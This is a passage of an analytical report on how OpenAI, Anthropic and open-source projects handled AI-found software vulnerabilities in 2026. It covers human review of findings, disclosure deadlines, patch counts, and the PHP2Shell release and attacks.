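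OpenAI kept this rule unchanged in its version of 22 September 2025, which was still the posted version in July 2026. The formal rule has therefore probably stayed the same since 2025, even though the models have become much better at finding flaws.

The September version expanded the cases in which OpenAI may publish a flaw without the consent of the software's maker. It added cases in which the law requires publication or the maker is unlikely to act. It also made an unresponsive maker one of the main grounds, which the August version had mentioned only as a possible exception. OpenAI may also share details with CISA and similar bodies inside and outside the United States without the maker's consent. These changes make the engineer's review more important, because a mistaken report could now spread before the maker has agreed that the flaw is real.

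OpenAI reserves the right to deviate from the rule, and it expects its procedures to "change substantially" as security testing becomes more automated.

### Reviewers from Trail of Bits

In June 2026 OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, a programme that finds and fixes flaws in open-source projects such as cURL, Go and Python. One of its pipelines takes publicly known flaws and searches other code for similar ones. It uses AI judges to filter out false positives and also checks for duplicates. An engineer then confirms the strongest remaining candidates by hand.

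According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), frontier models "produce a high volume of false positives", so engineers at Trail of Bits reviewed every issue before it reached a maintainer. They reproduced the evidence, reassessed the severity and checked each finding against the project's own documentation. The documentation matters because a crash is not always a vulnerability. If a library's documentation rules out a certain kind of input, for example, a crash on that input may show only that a programmer misused the library.

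The first five-day sprint led to dozens of merged patches and "hundreds" of issues. OpenAI describes the issues in one announcement as issues for review and in the other as security issues that Trail of Bits had identified, so it is unclear whether the engineers had already removed the false ones. Neither announcement includes the number they rejected, which would show how much maintainers gain from the human check.

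Flaws found in the Firefox browser provide better evidence that outsiders accept OpenAI's findings. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a new model on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI says the model found 81 unknown flaws that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, classified as high severity. Mozilla has released fixes. Mozilla, rather than OpenAI, judged these flaws, but the count excludes any reports that Mozilla rejected or rated lower, so it does not give an acceptance rate either.

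### More autonomy on OpenAI's own systems

OpenAI has automated more of the work on its own systems, which it builds, deploys and checks for flaws itself. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal security sprint that involved more than 250 people and grew into a permanent operation called the Defense Factory. Codex wrote all the patches. At first people reviewed the agents' work in small batches, and OpenAI automated the repetitive steps as the results proved reliable.

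OpenAI made separate decisions about how much work agents could do and what they were allowed to change, which is close to Zeltser's idea of a level for each kind of action. Agents took on more of the scanning and triage, but people still review consequential changes, including every fix before it goes live. OpenAI also cautiously limited automatic checks on deployed fixes. The checks could post comments on confirmed fixes but not reopen an issue, because a merged patch can take time to reach every machine and a check might wrongly report a failure in the meantime.

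The Defense Factory's false-positive rate was 0.81% after dynamic validation, in which agents try to reproduce a flaw in running software. This rate is compatible with the "high volume of false positives" that OpenAI described in June, because the two statements concern different stages. Agents reproduced only 19.5% of findings. If the 0.81% refers to those, which OpenAI does not specify, then 10,000 findings would include 1,950 reproduced flaws, about 16 of them false. The other 8,050 might be false alarms or real flaws that the agents couldn't reproduce. OpenAI can also build realistic test environments more easily for its own services than for someone else's software.

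OpenAI rolled back 0.53% of the fixes. This is far below the error rates in the tests of AI-written patches, but the two rates measure different things. Engineers usually roll back a fix because it has broken something, and a patch that leaves part of a flaw in place may break nothing. Human review had also removed some bad patches before they could be rolled back.

### What runs without approval

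Neither company's documentation describes a setting that applies or merges a fix without a person's approval. According to OpenAI's help page, *Codex Security*, the product does not automatically modify a customer's code. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*, the user reviews a finding and creates the pull request from its page.

OpenAI kept this arrangement when it presented a commercial Daybreak Defense Factory on 12 November 2026. The product runs scans and patching remotely "at the push of a button" (OpenAI, *Frontier intelligence for cybersecurity*) and prepares fixes for a team to review. Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026) reports that developers can examine, test and adjust the patches before integrating them.

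In the table, "L2 at most" means a person must approve the step and may also carry it out by hand, which would make it L1.

| What goes out | Who approves it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep's report to a maintainer | An expert at Google | L2 at most |
| CodeMender's patch for an open-source project, 2025 | Google's researchers | L2 at most |
| CodeMender's patch through OSS-Fuzz, 2026 | Google's engineers, during the beta | L2 |
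| CodeMender's patch for a customer's code | The customer's developer | L2 at most |
| Codex Security's pull request | The customer's developer | L2 |
| OpenAI's report to an outside maintainer | A security engineer | L2 at most |
| Codex Security's comment on a pull request | Nobody, once automatic reviews are on | L3 |

Google Cloud says that CodeMender can run as a "headless" agent in an automated pipeline, without a person operating it. Its rule that a developer must approve each patch still applies, but the patch is a set of changes on the customer's own machine, so a customer could presumably write a script to commit it without that approval. To prevent this, a company needs a rule in its code repository that blocks unreviewed changes, whatever tool produced them.

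The comments in the last row are an exception to human approval, although they send information and do not change code. According to OpenAI's *Scaling cyber defenders with Daybreak*, a customer can have Codex Security review every pull request when it opens or after each new change. Anyone who can see the pull request can read the findings it posts, which in a public project includes attackers. The risk is small if the flaw is only in the proposed code, which users don't have yet. But the system also reads the surrounding code, and a comment that revealed an older flaw there would make it public before any engineer had looked at it.

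OpenAI recommends a read-only sandbox for unattended reviews in a build pipeline. The sandbox prevents the reviewing agent from changing the code, but it doesn't prevent the pipeline from publishing what the agent writes. OpenAI's engineers must check a machine-found flaw before telling an outside maintainer about it, but customers who turn on automatic comments have no equivalent check unless they add one.

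## Anthropic's vulnerability reports, with and without outside review

OpenAI requires a security engineer to check every machine-found flaw before the company reports it to an outside maintainer. Anthropic has engaged six security firms to do a similar check on the flaws its models find, but by its own count it sent nearly two-thirds of its reports without that check.

### Project Glasswing and the Mythos models

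On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws. The aim was to fix important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic did not release the model to the public at that stage because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse.

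Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), updated on 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals and created three tiers of access, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

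Glasswing's partners could patch their own code, but Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that other people maintain, where it can only report flaws and suggest fixes. One flaw it found, now patched, was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that forged certificates, the digital documents that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine.

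### From candidate to patch

Every finding starts as a candidate, which is any distinct crash or suspected flaw that a Claude model finds. It can reach the maintainer by two routes. On the reviewed route, an outside firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report. On the direct route, Anthropic sends the finding to the maintainer without this independent check.

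Anthropic calls a flaw "disclosed" as soon as it has told the maintainer. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, warned readers of a security mailing list that "disclosed" does not mean the flaw is public. A finding counts as acknowledged once the maintainer responds, and as patched once the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

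Anthropic (2026) published the first figures on a public dashboard on 22 May. The latest are from 2 November (Anthropic (2026)).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
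| Acknowledged | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The May column covers only Mythos Preview, while the November column includes other Claude models. Even so, the firms are falling behind. Between the two dates, the number of candidates grew by about 91 a day, and the firms reviewed about 27 a day. At that pace, they would need more than three years to review the remaining 31,590, even if Anthropic stopped scanning.

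Faster review would not clear the whole queue. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out after review. Some of the other 4,147 findings were bugs that someone had already reported. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the rest are real bugs it has not yet had the capacity to report.

The 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the firms judged real, including duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those in code that attackers can't normally reach. The share may be different among unreviewed candidates, because the firms review the findings that look most serious first.

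### Whether the gate moved

In May, 71% of Anthropic's reports had gone directly to maintainers, compared with 63% in November. Anthropic changed its counting in between, so the drop may not mean that outside review had become slightly more common. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reported findings turned out to duplicate the company's other findings, and that the November totals leave these out.

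In Anthropic's older count, which included duplicates, at least 72% of reports went directly to maintainers without outside review. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports this way. That fits the dashboard if most of the duplicates were also sent directly, since the dashboard's 3,225 direct reports plus the 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's public records make 4,879. The number of reviewed reports did not fall in the recount, so it was at most 1,862 in October.

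The approval requirement for reports therefore hardly changed between May and the autumn, and the apparent drop to 63% is probably due to the recount. The volume changed far more, with direct reports nearly tripling even without duplicates.

Anthropic's written policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, gives a different impression. It states that every report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed". "Generally" implies that unreviewed reports are exceptions, but they are the majority. The policy would be consistent with this if it covered only reviewed findings, and Anthropic has said that its latest changes to the policy don't apply to findings without human review. But a maintainer then couldn't tell from the quoted sentence whether a person has checked the next report.

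Direct reports appear to get no human assessment inside Anthropic either. In May the company called them "unvetted" and wrote that it sent them "without further assessment". On the November dashboard, Anthropic writes that they lack "the same independent check". This wording doesn't rule out an internal check, but the company describes none and warns only that the reports may contain false positives.

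It is less clear how many maintainers asked for unreviewed reports. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers had requested all 1,129 direct reports. The statement that Poireault quotes also describes the recipients as maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. But by November Anthropic had dropped "at their request" from the dashboard's label, and it explained that direct disclosure "also" happens when maintainers request it. This implies that some direct reports were unrequested. Anthropic does not say how many reports were requested or unrequested.

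A maintainer who asks for raw findings has agreed to check them. Anthropic also seems to reserve the outside firms for the flaws that could do the most damage. In May, Mythos Preview rated only 175 of the 1,129 reports sent directly to maintainers as high or critical.

On the autonomy scale, a report that an outside firm writes is L1. A direct report is harder to place, because in May Anthropic's staff took the final step of sending these reports, but nobody assessed the findings first. This gives the maintainer little more protection than L3.

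### Unreviewed reports by subscription

On 8 October Anthropic turned the direct route into a service called OSS Scanner. Projects that join receive free periodic scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page describes the service as an optional fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Anthropic wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it remained "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

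Anthropic's scanning service is L3 because its reports go out without human review, but only to projects whose maintainers have enrolled and can pause or leave the service. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version. Anthropic said that 85 met its standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

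The curl project had a less encouraging experience. On 5 November, soon after enrolling, it received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, gives the project's verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se).

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

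The completely wrong report described curl's safe behaviour as a flaw and proposed a patch that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. A system that merged such patches automatically would have made curl less secure.

These verdicts are more consistent with Anthropic's test than they seem. In 41 of the 45 reports (91%), the model had found a real problem, but only five reports (11%) described vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Anthropic had rated 44 of the reports low severity and one medium, whereas its test covered only findings rated high or critical. Curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability.

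The share of ordinary bugs was still unusually high, at 80%, compared with about 43% among all the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in 2026. A human reviewer could have removed or at least relabelled many of these reports before they reached volunteers who were already short of time. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability, and writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

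OSS Scanner has also found a serious flaw in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file. Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, used the scanner and reported the flaw, so in this case a person was involved before curl's maintainers heard about it. The maintainers rated the flaw's severity high but thought a successful attack was unlikely.

### Shorter deadlines from January 2027

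Publishing a flaw is more dangerous than reporting it to the maintainer, because attackers can read the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026) sets shorter deadlines for flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027.

| | Reported before 2027 | Reported from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a high or critical flaw | After 90 days | After 30 days |
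| Publish any other flaw | After 90 days | After 45 days |
| Turn to an outside coordinator if the maintainer doesn't reply | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Publish full technical details once a patch exists | After 45 days | After 30 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using | After 7 days | After 7 days |

Anthropic argues that the 90-day convention rested on two assumptions that no longer hold: that people write fixes at human speed, and that nobody else would find the same bug in the meantime. If a second model can find the bug, secrecy protects users for a shorter time, and a long deadline mainly helps whoever finds it next.

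Some evidence supports the second point. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 published findings that had a patch before Anthropic reported them, presumably because somebody else had found them first. OpenAI expects the opposite, that fixes will take longer, so its 2025 policy sets no standard deadline.

Judging by the patches so far, many maintainers would miss the new deadlines. Anthropic wrote in May that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but this average presumably covers only bugs that had already been patched. By early September, all 1,596 reports from before 22 May were more than 90 days old, and the dashboard showed 421 patches in total. Even if all 421 were for those early reports, only 26% of the reports would have led to a patch.

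The policy lets a maintainer who is making progress ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic will agree on separate timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. Some high- and critical-severity flaws reported under the old rules had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, so in November Anthropic gave their maintainers another 30 days.

Severity ratings will matter more under the new rules because they determine whether a maintainer has 30 days or 45. Claude tends to rate flaws too highly. Garrity found that, among published findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's policy is generally to defer to the maintainer when they disagree.

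Findings without human review, including those from OSS Scanner, can reach maintainers immediately, but the new publication deadlines don't apply to them. According to Pogorelec, such findings had no mandatory deadline under the old rules either. If a person later validated one, a 90-day period could begin when the maintainer heard about the validation.

### Why one count has 217 fixes and the other 629

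The most persistent critic of Glasswing's results is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls this a "staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date.

The 629 is a total on the dashboard on Anthropic's website. VulnCheck took the 217 from the site's disclosure ledger, which has one entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Poireault gives VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger's 7,349 entries.

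| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The first two rows add up to 5,083, four fewer than the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. So the ledger and the dashboard seem to cover the same reports, and about 412 of the patched flaws are probably among the 4,866 that the ledger lists only as reported.

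The delay before publication may be part of the reason. Anthropic reveals a finding's project and details only when its disclosure window closes, and it generally waits 45 days after a patch before giving full technical details. But this can't be the whole reason, because the 421 patches on the dashboard in early September were all more than 45 days old by 2 November. Anthropic must have held some findings back for longer or been slow to update their status. VulnCheck also thinks a bug in the ledger inflates the number of findings marked as reported.

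So 629 is probably closer to the number of flaws with a patch, while 217 is closer to the number that outsiders can check in the ledger. VulnCheck has itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, which supports the higher figure. Its claim that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes in two months is correct for the ledger, but the dashboard's total rose by 208 in that time.

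The choice of denominator also exaggerates the failure, because it includes flaws that maintainers hadn't been told about and so couldn't fix. They had received reports of only 5,087. Of those, 12% had a patch, up from 6% in May. That rate is still low, and the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November.

In the ledger, "duplicate" means that Anthropic listed the same bug twice among its own findings. Bugs that others had already found are listed under "withdrawn", along with several other kinds of entry. VulnCheck also argues that the many duplicates cast doubt on the 94.2% rate and show what happens when findings wait so long that someone else fixes them first. The duplicates do show poor sorting before the reports went out, which is a fair criticism of the direct route, but they are not evidence that outsiders found the bugs first.

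The security writer Bruce Schneier made a broader complaint on 8 June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He wrote that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

Anthropic gave three reasons in its May update for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in their 90-day window. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and may miss some. Maintainers also already had more security work than they could handle. The first reason was sound in May, but by September it no longer applied to the early reports, because their 90-day windows had ended. The other two still apply.

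Severity is probably another reason. In May, 75 of the 530 reported high- or critical-severity flaws had a patch (14%), compared with 22 of the other 1,066 (2%). Most direct reports were in the second group, and a volunteer may reasonably leave a minor bug until later.

The ledger partly meets Schneier's demand for evidence. For each finding, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's full details. Nobody can work back from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic releases the details, anyone can compute the hash again and confirm that they haven't changed. This makes it hard to invent or improve a finding afterwards. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is real, and the ledger leaves out roughly 30,000 candidates. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported in June that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without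 Anthropic revealing them, so outsiders could not yet check them.

### Claude Security and the customer's approval

Anthropic applies a stricter rule to its commercial product, Claude Security, which scans a customer's own code. The first version appeared in February 2026. Anthropic promised in *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) that "nothing is applied without human approval".

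To use Claude Security, a customer selects a code repository and starts a scan. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* says that Claude then describes each finding, its severity, how to reproduce it and how confident the model is that it is real. Claude re-examines each finding to filter out false positives, but no outside firm reviews the findings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security* page, the product can also scan on a schedule, send new findings to the team's other tools and prepare a patch in a separate branch, a copy of the code where changes don't affect the main version. Someone on the customer's team then inspects the changes and decides whether to use them.

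Scheduled scanning and notification are thus at L3, while applying a patch stays at L2. Anthropic kept this division when it moved the product to a much stronger model. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Claude Security had begun running its scans on Mythos 5 and that a person still had to approve any fix before deployment. TNW (2026) also reported that a person must review and approve every patch.

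The customers' results suggest that human approval isn't what slows open-source patching. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Claude Security to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks since the public beta began. That is about 100 a day, even though a person had to approve each patch. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the open-source flaws, although Anthropic had started scanning in February. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and have to go through coordinated disclosure. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers took part or how many of their patches were correct.

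## Who merges and installs a fix

A company that scans its own code with Claude Security can approve, merge and install a patch without asking anyone outside the company. An open-source fix needs a maintainer to merge it and then everyone who runs the software to install it. Both groups struggled to keep up in 2026, as AI systems found more and more flaws.

### How open-source projects decide what to merge

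PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, has a small security team of volunteers and paid developers. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the team uses Daybreak Red, a service that OpenAI restricts to approved defenders, to trace a proof of vulnerability through PHP's code, check whether the claimed impact is realistic, and group reports that share a cause. A person then tries to reproduce the flaw, sets its severity, and writes or reviews the patch. AI therefore only advises on reports (L1), and any patch it drafts is at most L2.

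Between 1 July and 14 October 2026, PHP's team published 15 CVEs and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, didn't reproduce or didn't describe a vulnerability. That is 121 outcomes in 105 days, a little over one a day, and a backlog remained. At that pace, the team would need about 39 days to handle the 45 reports that Anthropic's scanner sent curl in a single email, though this estimate is rough because some reports take far longer than others. According to Daubois, ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real bug.

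Curl's maintainers closed their public bug bounty after unverified AI-written reports overwhelmed the reviewers, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. They have still let two programmes, Anthropic's OSS Scanner and OpenAI's Patch the Planet, scan curl with AI. The maintainers judge each finding themselves, which is how they caught the proposed patch that would have created a vulnerability.

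Every Linux kernel patch carries a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies the right to submit it. The kernel's documentation on AI coding assistants forbids AI systems from adding that line. The person who submits an AI-assisted patch must review the code, take responsibility for it and credit the AI in a separate "Assisted-by" line. A maintainer of that part of the kernel then decides whether to accept the patch.

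The kernel's developers are less strict about copying accepted fixes into older supported versions. A tool called AUTOSEL uses AI to pick out fixes that those versions may need and posts them to a mailing list. If nobody objects within about a week, the fix normally goes in. This is closer to L3 than L2 because silence counts as approval. The risk is lower than with a new patch because a maintainer has already accepted the same change for the main kernel, but the change may not suit the older code.

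### Requests to slow the reports down

The Cloud Security Alliance says that several maintainers asked Anthropic to send vulnerability reports more slowly so that they would have time to design patches. Each report creates work and often starts a deadline. Suppose a team can handle seven reports a week and receives ten. After six months, 78 reports are waiting, and a new one waits about 11 weeks before the team looks at it. If the finder publishes after 30 days, attackers could read about the flaw before the team does.

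A team can avoid this for the worst flaws by sorting the queue, but sorting also takes time, and AI systems tend to overrate severity. By November, only about one in eight of Anthropic's reports had led to a patch.

The argument against delaying reports is that somebody else, possibly an attacker, may find the same flaw in the meantime. In August, two groups reported the same critical PHP flaw on the same day, and a third reported it within two weeks. It seems reasonable to delay reports of minor flaws, which maintainers rarely patch quickly anyway, and to send reports of serious flaws immediately.

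Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* recommends that maintainers start by automating the search for duplicates, which even simple AI tools do well. False alarms and inflated severity ratings are harder to deal with. The most effective remedy was documentation of what a project does and doesn't treat as a vulnerability, with a file that directs AI systems to it. Such documentation sharply reduced the false positives among candidate bugs for PyCA, a group that maintains cryptography software for Python.

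### Sending engineers along with the reports

Patch the Planet provides maintainers with engineers to help them, as well as findings. In its first week, engineers from Trail of Bits worked on 19 projects, opened 64 pull requests and filed 51 public issues. Maintainers merged 37 patches and closed 19 of the issues with a fix. Many other findings were still going through private disclosure.

The 37 merged patches include new tests, automatic security scans and ordinary corrections, so the total is not a count of repaired vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits suggests that its best contributions may not have been security fixes. Later totals do not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether maintainers kept merging at this rate after the engineers' first full-time week.

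Maintainers can merge fixes very quickly when they are available. Trail of Bits privately reported several flaws in aiohttp, a Python library for web connections. The maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes themselves within hours, seven of them in one five-hour period. They had received a few findings that engineers had already checked, which are much easier to act on than a long list of possible bugs.

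### Automatic merging in company repositories

A company can merge some patches to its own code automatically because it doesn't need a volunteer's consent. On GitHub, where many companies keep their code, an administrator can set conditions that a change must meet before it enters the main version. These can include a minimum number of approvals, approval from a code owner (the person or team responsible for those files), passing tests, a code scan without serious findings and a successful trial deployment. The auto-merge feature then merges the change as soon as it meets all the conditions.

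Auto-merge doesn't itself remove the approval gate. Whether a person has to approve depends on the other conditions.

| Conditions for merging | What happens to an AI-written patch | Level |
|---|---|---|
| A human code owner's approval and passing tests | It merges after the code owner approves | L2 |
| One approval and passing tests, with scripts allowed to approve | It can merge after a script approves | L3 |
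| Passing tests only | It merges when the tests pass | L3 |

GitHub has an easily overlooked setting (the middle row) that lets automated workflows approve pull requests, so "one approval required" doesn't always mean that a person has looked at the change. Administrators can also let particular people or programs bypass the rules. A company that wants L2 has to check both settings and the number of approvals required.

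The best evidence on fast merging comes from a simpler kind of fix, updating an outside package that has a known flaw. Dependabot, a GitHub tool, opens a pull request for the update when a repaired version exists. Alfadel, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, found that JavaScript projects merged about 65% of these requests, often within a day. They didn't measure how many were merged without anyone reading the change. GitHub's documentation includes a sample script that merges some Dependabot updates automatically, which suggests that some projects do this.

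Package updates are a poor guide to AI-written patches. When Dependabot proposes a package update, the package's own maintainers have already accepted the fix, and other users may have been running it for days. Nobody has yet tried a patch that an AI system has just written for a company's private code.

There is little public evidence that companies merge AI-written security fixes without a human reviewer. OpenAI has automated much of its internal patching but still has people review every fix before it goes live. Companies that rely only on tests to approve fixes have little reason to announce it, so the practice may be more common than the evidence suggests. Relying only on tests would be risky for serious flaws, because many AI-written patches that pass an ordinary project's tests are still wrong.

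### PHP2Shell, a flaw first noticed in 2024

In October 2026, operators around the world had to decide within hours whether to install a fix for PHP. The fix addressed two related flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains both flaws. PHP limits how much memory each request may use. In the first flaw, a request that reached this limit at the wrong moment could leave half-finished internal data behind. PHP could later treat that data as valid and corrupt its own memory. In the second, a fatal error could leave PHP pointing to memory from an earlier request. The next request to the same worker, a process that handles requests one after another, could then use that memory.

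*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found the memory-limit problem before attackers did. A developer working for the PHP Foundation had noticed the first signs of it two years earlier, in 2024, while fixing an issue from an outside audit. The security team drafted several solutions, but each risked breaking existing programs, making servers easier to crash or forcing changes on many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus, and nobody had a working attack, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

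On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, reported a way to exploit the problem. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported it on 24 August. After AI-assisted research showed that the flaw was dangerous, fixing it became the foundation's top priority. The foundation calls the earlier delay a "structural failure", and the security team is changing its process so that a majority can decide.

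The fix took 71 days from Calif's report to release, even with people working through weekends. Anthropic did not report this flaw, but its deadlines for 2027 would have expired on 24 September even with the usual extension, almost four weeks before PHP had a fix.

### The leak and the attacks

The foundation planned to release the fix on 22 October. Two days earlier, the identifiers of the two flaws began to circulate online.

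| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | A decoy server run by Amazon records an apparent attempt to exploit PHP2Shell |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The identifiers begin to circulate |
| 20 October, 21:57 | The security firm OffSeq records its first suspicious request |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Amazon records the first of several further attempts |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled time of the emergency release |
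| 26 October | CISA lists the flaws as exploited |
| 29 October | CISA's deadline for federal agencies |

PHP's developers had announced the release on 20 October without describing the flaws. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes their warning that they might release it earlier if details became public or attacks began. They had already brought the release forward by a day, but the foundation said it couldn't release the fix immediately because packaging wasn't finished.

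According to the foundation, two of the companies involved made the situation worse (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and copies kept circulating after the company deleted it. Chainguard, which distributes ready-to-run software, had received the patch in advance and released it early on 21 October. Its customers got the fix sooner, but attackers could study it while everyone else was still waiting. Chainguard didn't respond to Greig's request for comment.

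Many operators responded by taking their sites offline, hundreds of them on 21 October alone, according to Greig. TechTarget reported that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to theirs. Like containment, going offline is disruptive but easy to undo. It gave operators time to install the update without leaving their servers exposed.

The attacks were numerous but mostly unsuccessful. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) recorded requests from nine addresses in the first 48 hours, using decoys that could capture attempts but could not be broken into. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that another group had counted more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses by 26 October. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity saw 35 attacks succeed against his decoys, but he had deliberately set them up to make the attack easier.

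According to a later report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *PHP2Shell*, the security company Dream Research found signs of an apparently AI-assisted campaign that had taken full control of 25 servers, some of them in an environment linked to the US government. The attackers combined the PHP2Shell flaw with a second flaw in the operating system's kernel.

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether the response was justified or an overreaction. One explanation for the low number of victims is that the attacker's requests must reach the same worker in the right order, and other visitors' requests disrupt this on a busy site. But SC Media UK also reports that the head of Trail of Bits claims his company has an unreleased exploit that works on busy servers with ordinary settings. If he is right, busy sites were less safe than that explanation suggests, and attackers may not have had time to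 build a similar exploit.

The low number of victims doesn't by itself show whether closing sites was justified, because millions of servers received the fix that same week. Operators also had to decide on 21 October, when they knew that details had leaked and that an unauthenticated attack on default settings was possible. Closing a site for a few hours was a reasonable precaution on that evidence, at least for sites that held valuable data and could tolerate the interruption.

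### Who could install the fix

For many websites, the hosting company installs PHP. DreamHost, one such company, announced that it had applied the updates across its entire network. Its decision covered every customer at once, including any who would have preferred to test the new version first. Site owners who ran their own servers had to update PHP themselves.

Others had no ready-made update to install. PHP's developers released new versions only for PHP 8.2 and later, although the flaws go back to version 5.4. OffSeq notes that the fix was also available as source code for three older versions, but somebody has to build PHP from that code. Greig cites an estimate by the research group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

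He also cites a VirusTotal analysis of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or 15%, showed a version that PHP's developers no longer support. Only 85,000, under 2%, ran the latest releases available before the emergency. Not all of these servers were necessarily vulnerable, and many hide their version, but few operators seem to have kept PHP fully up to date.

By 27 October, more than 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services had the patch, according to figures from the scanning company Censys in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026). That is 24% in six days. If half of the services could never receive the patch, nearly half of the rest had it.

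### More patches and shorter deadlines

PHP2Shell came in a month when operators already had many fixes to install. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year and attributes the volume to language models. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one monthly update, so administrators didn't have to approve 1,400 separate changes. But they also can't accept some of the fixes in a bundle and postpone the rest. As a bundle grows, an administrator's approval of it becomes weaker evidence that they judged any particular fix worth installing.

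The United States had shortened its official deadlines in June. Under the earlier rules, according to Automox, a company that sells patching software, federal agencies had 15 days to patch internet-facing flaws and about two weeks for flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited. CISA (2026) replaced both rules on 10 June with a directive known as BOD 26-04. The new deadlines depend on four criteria:

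- The affected system is exposed to the internet.
- Attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw.
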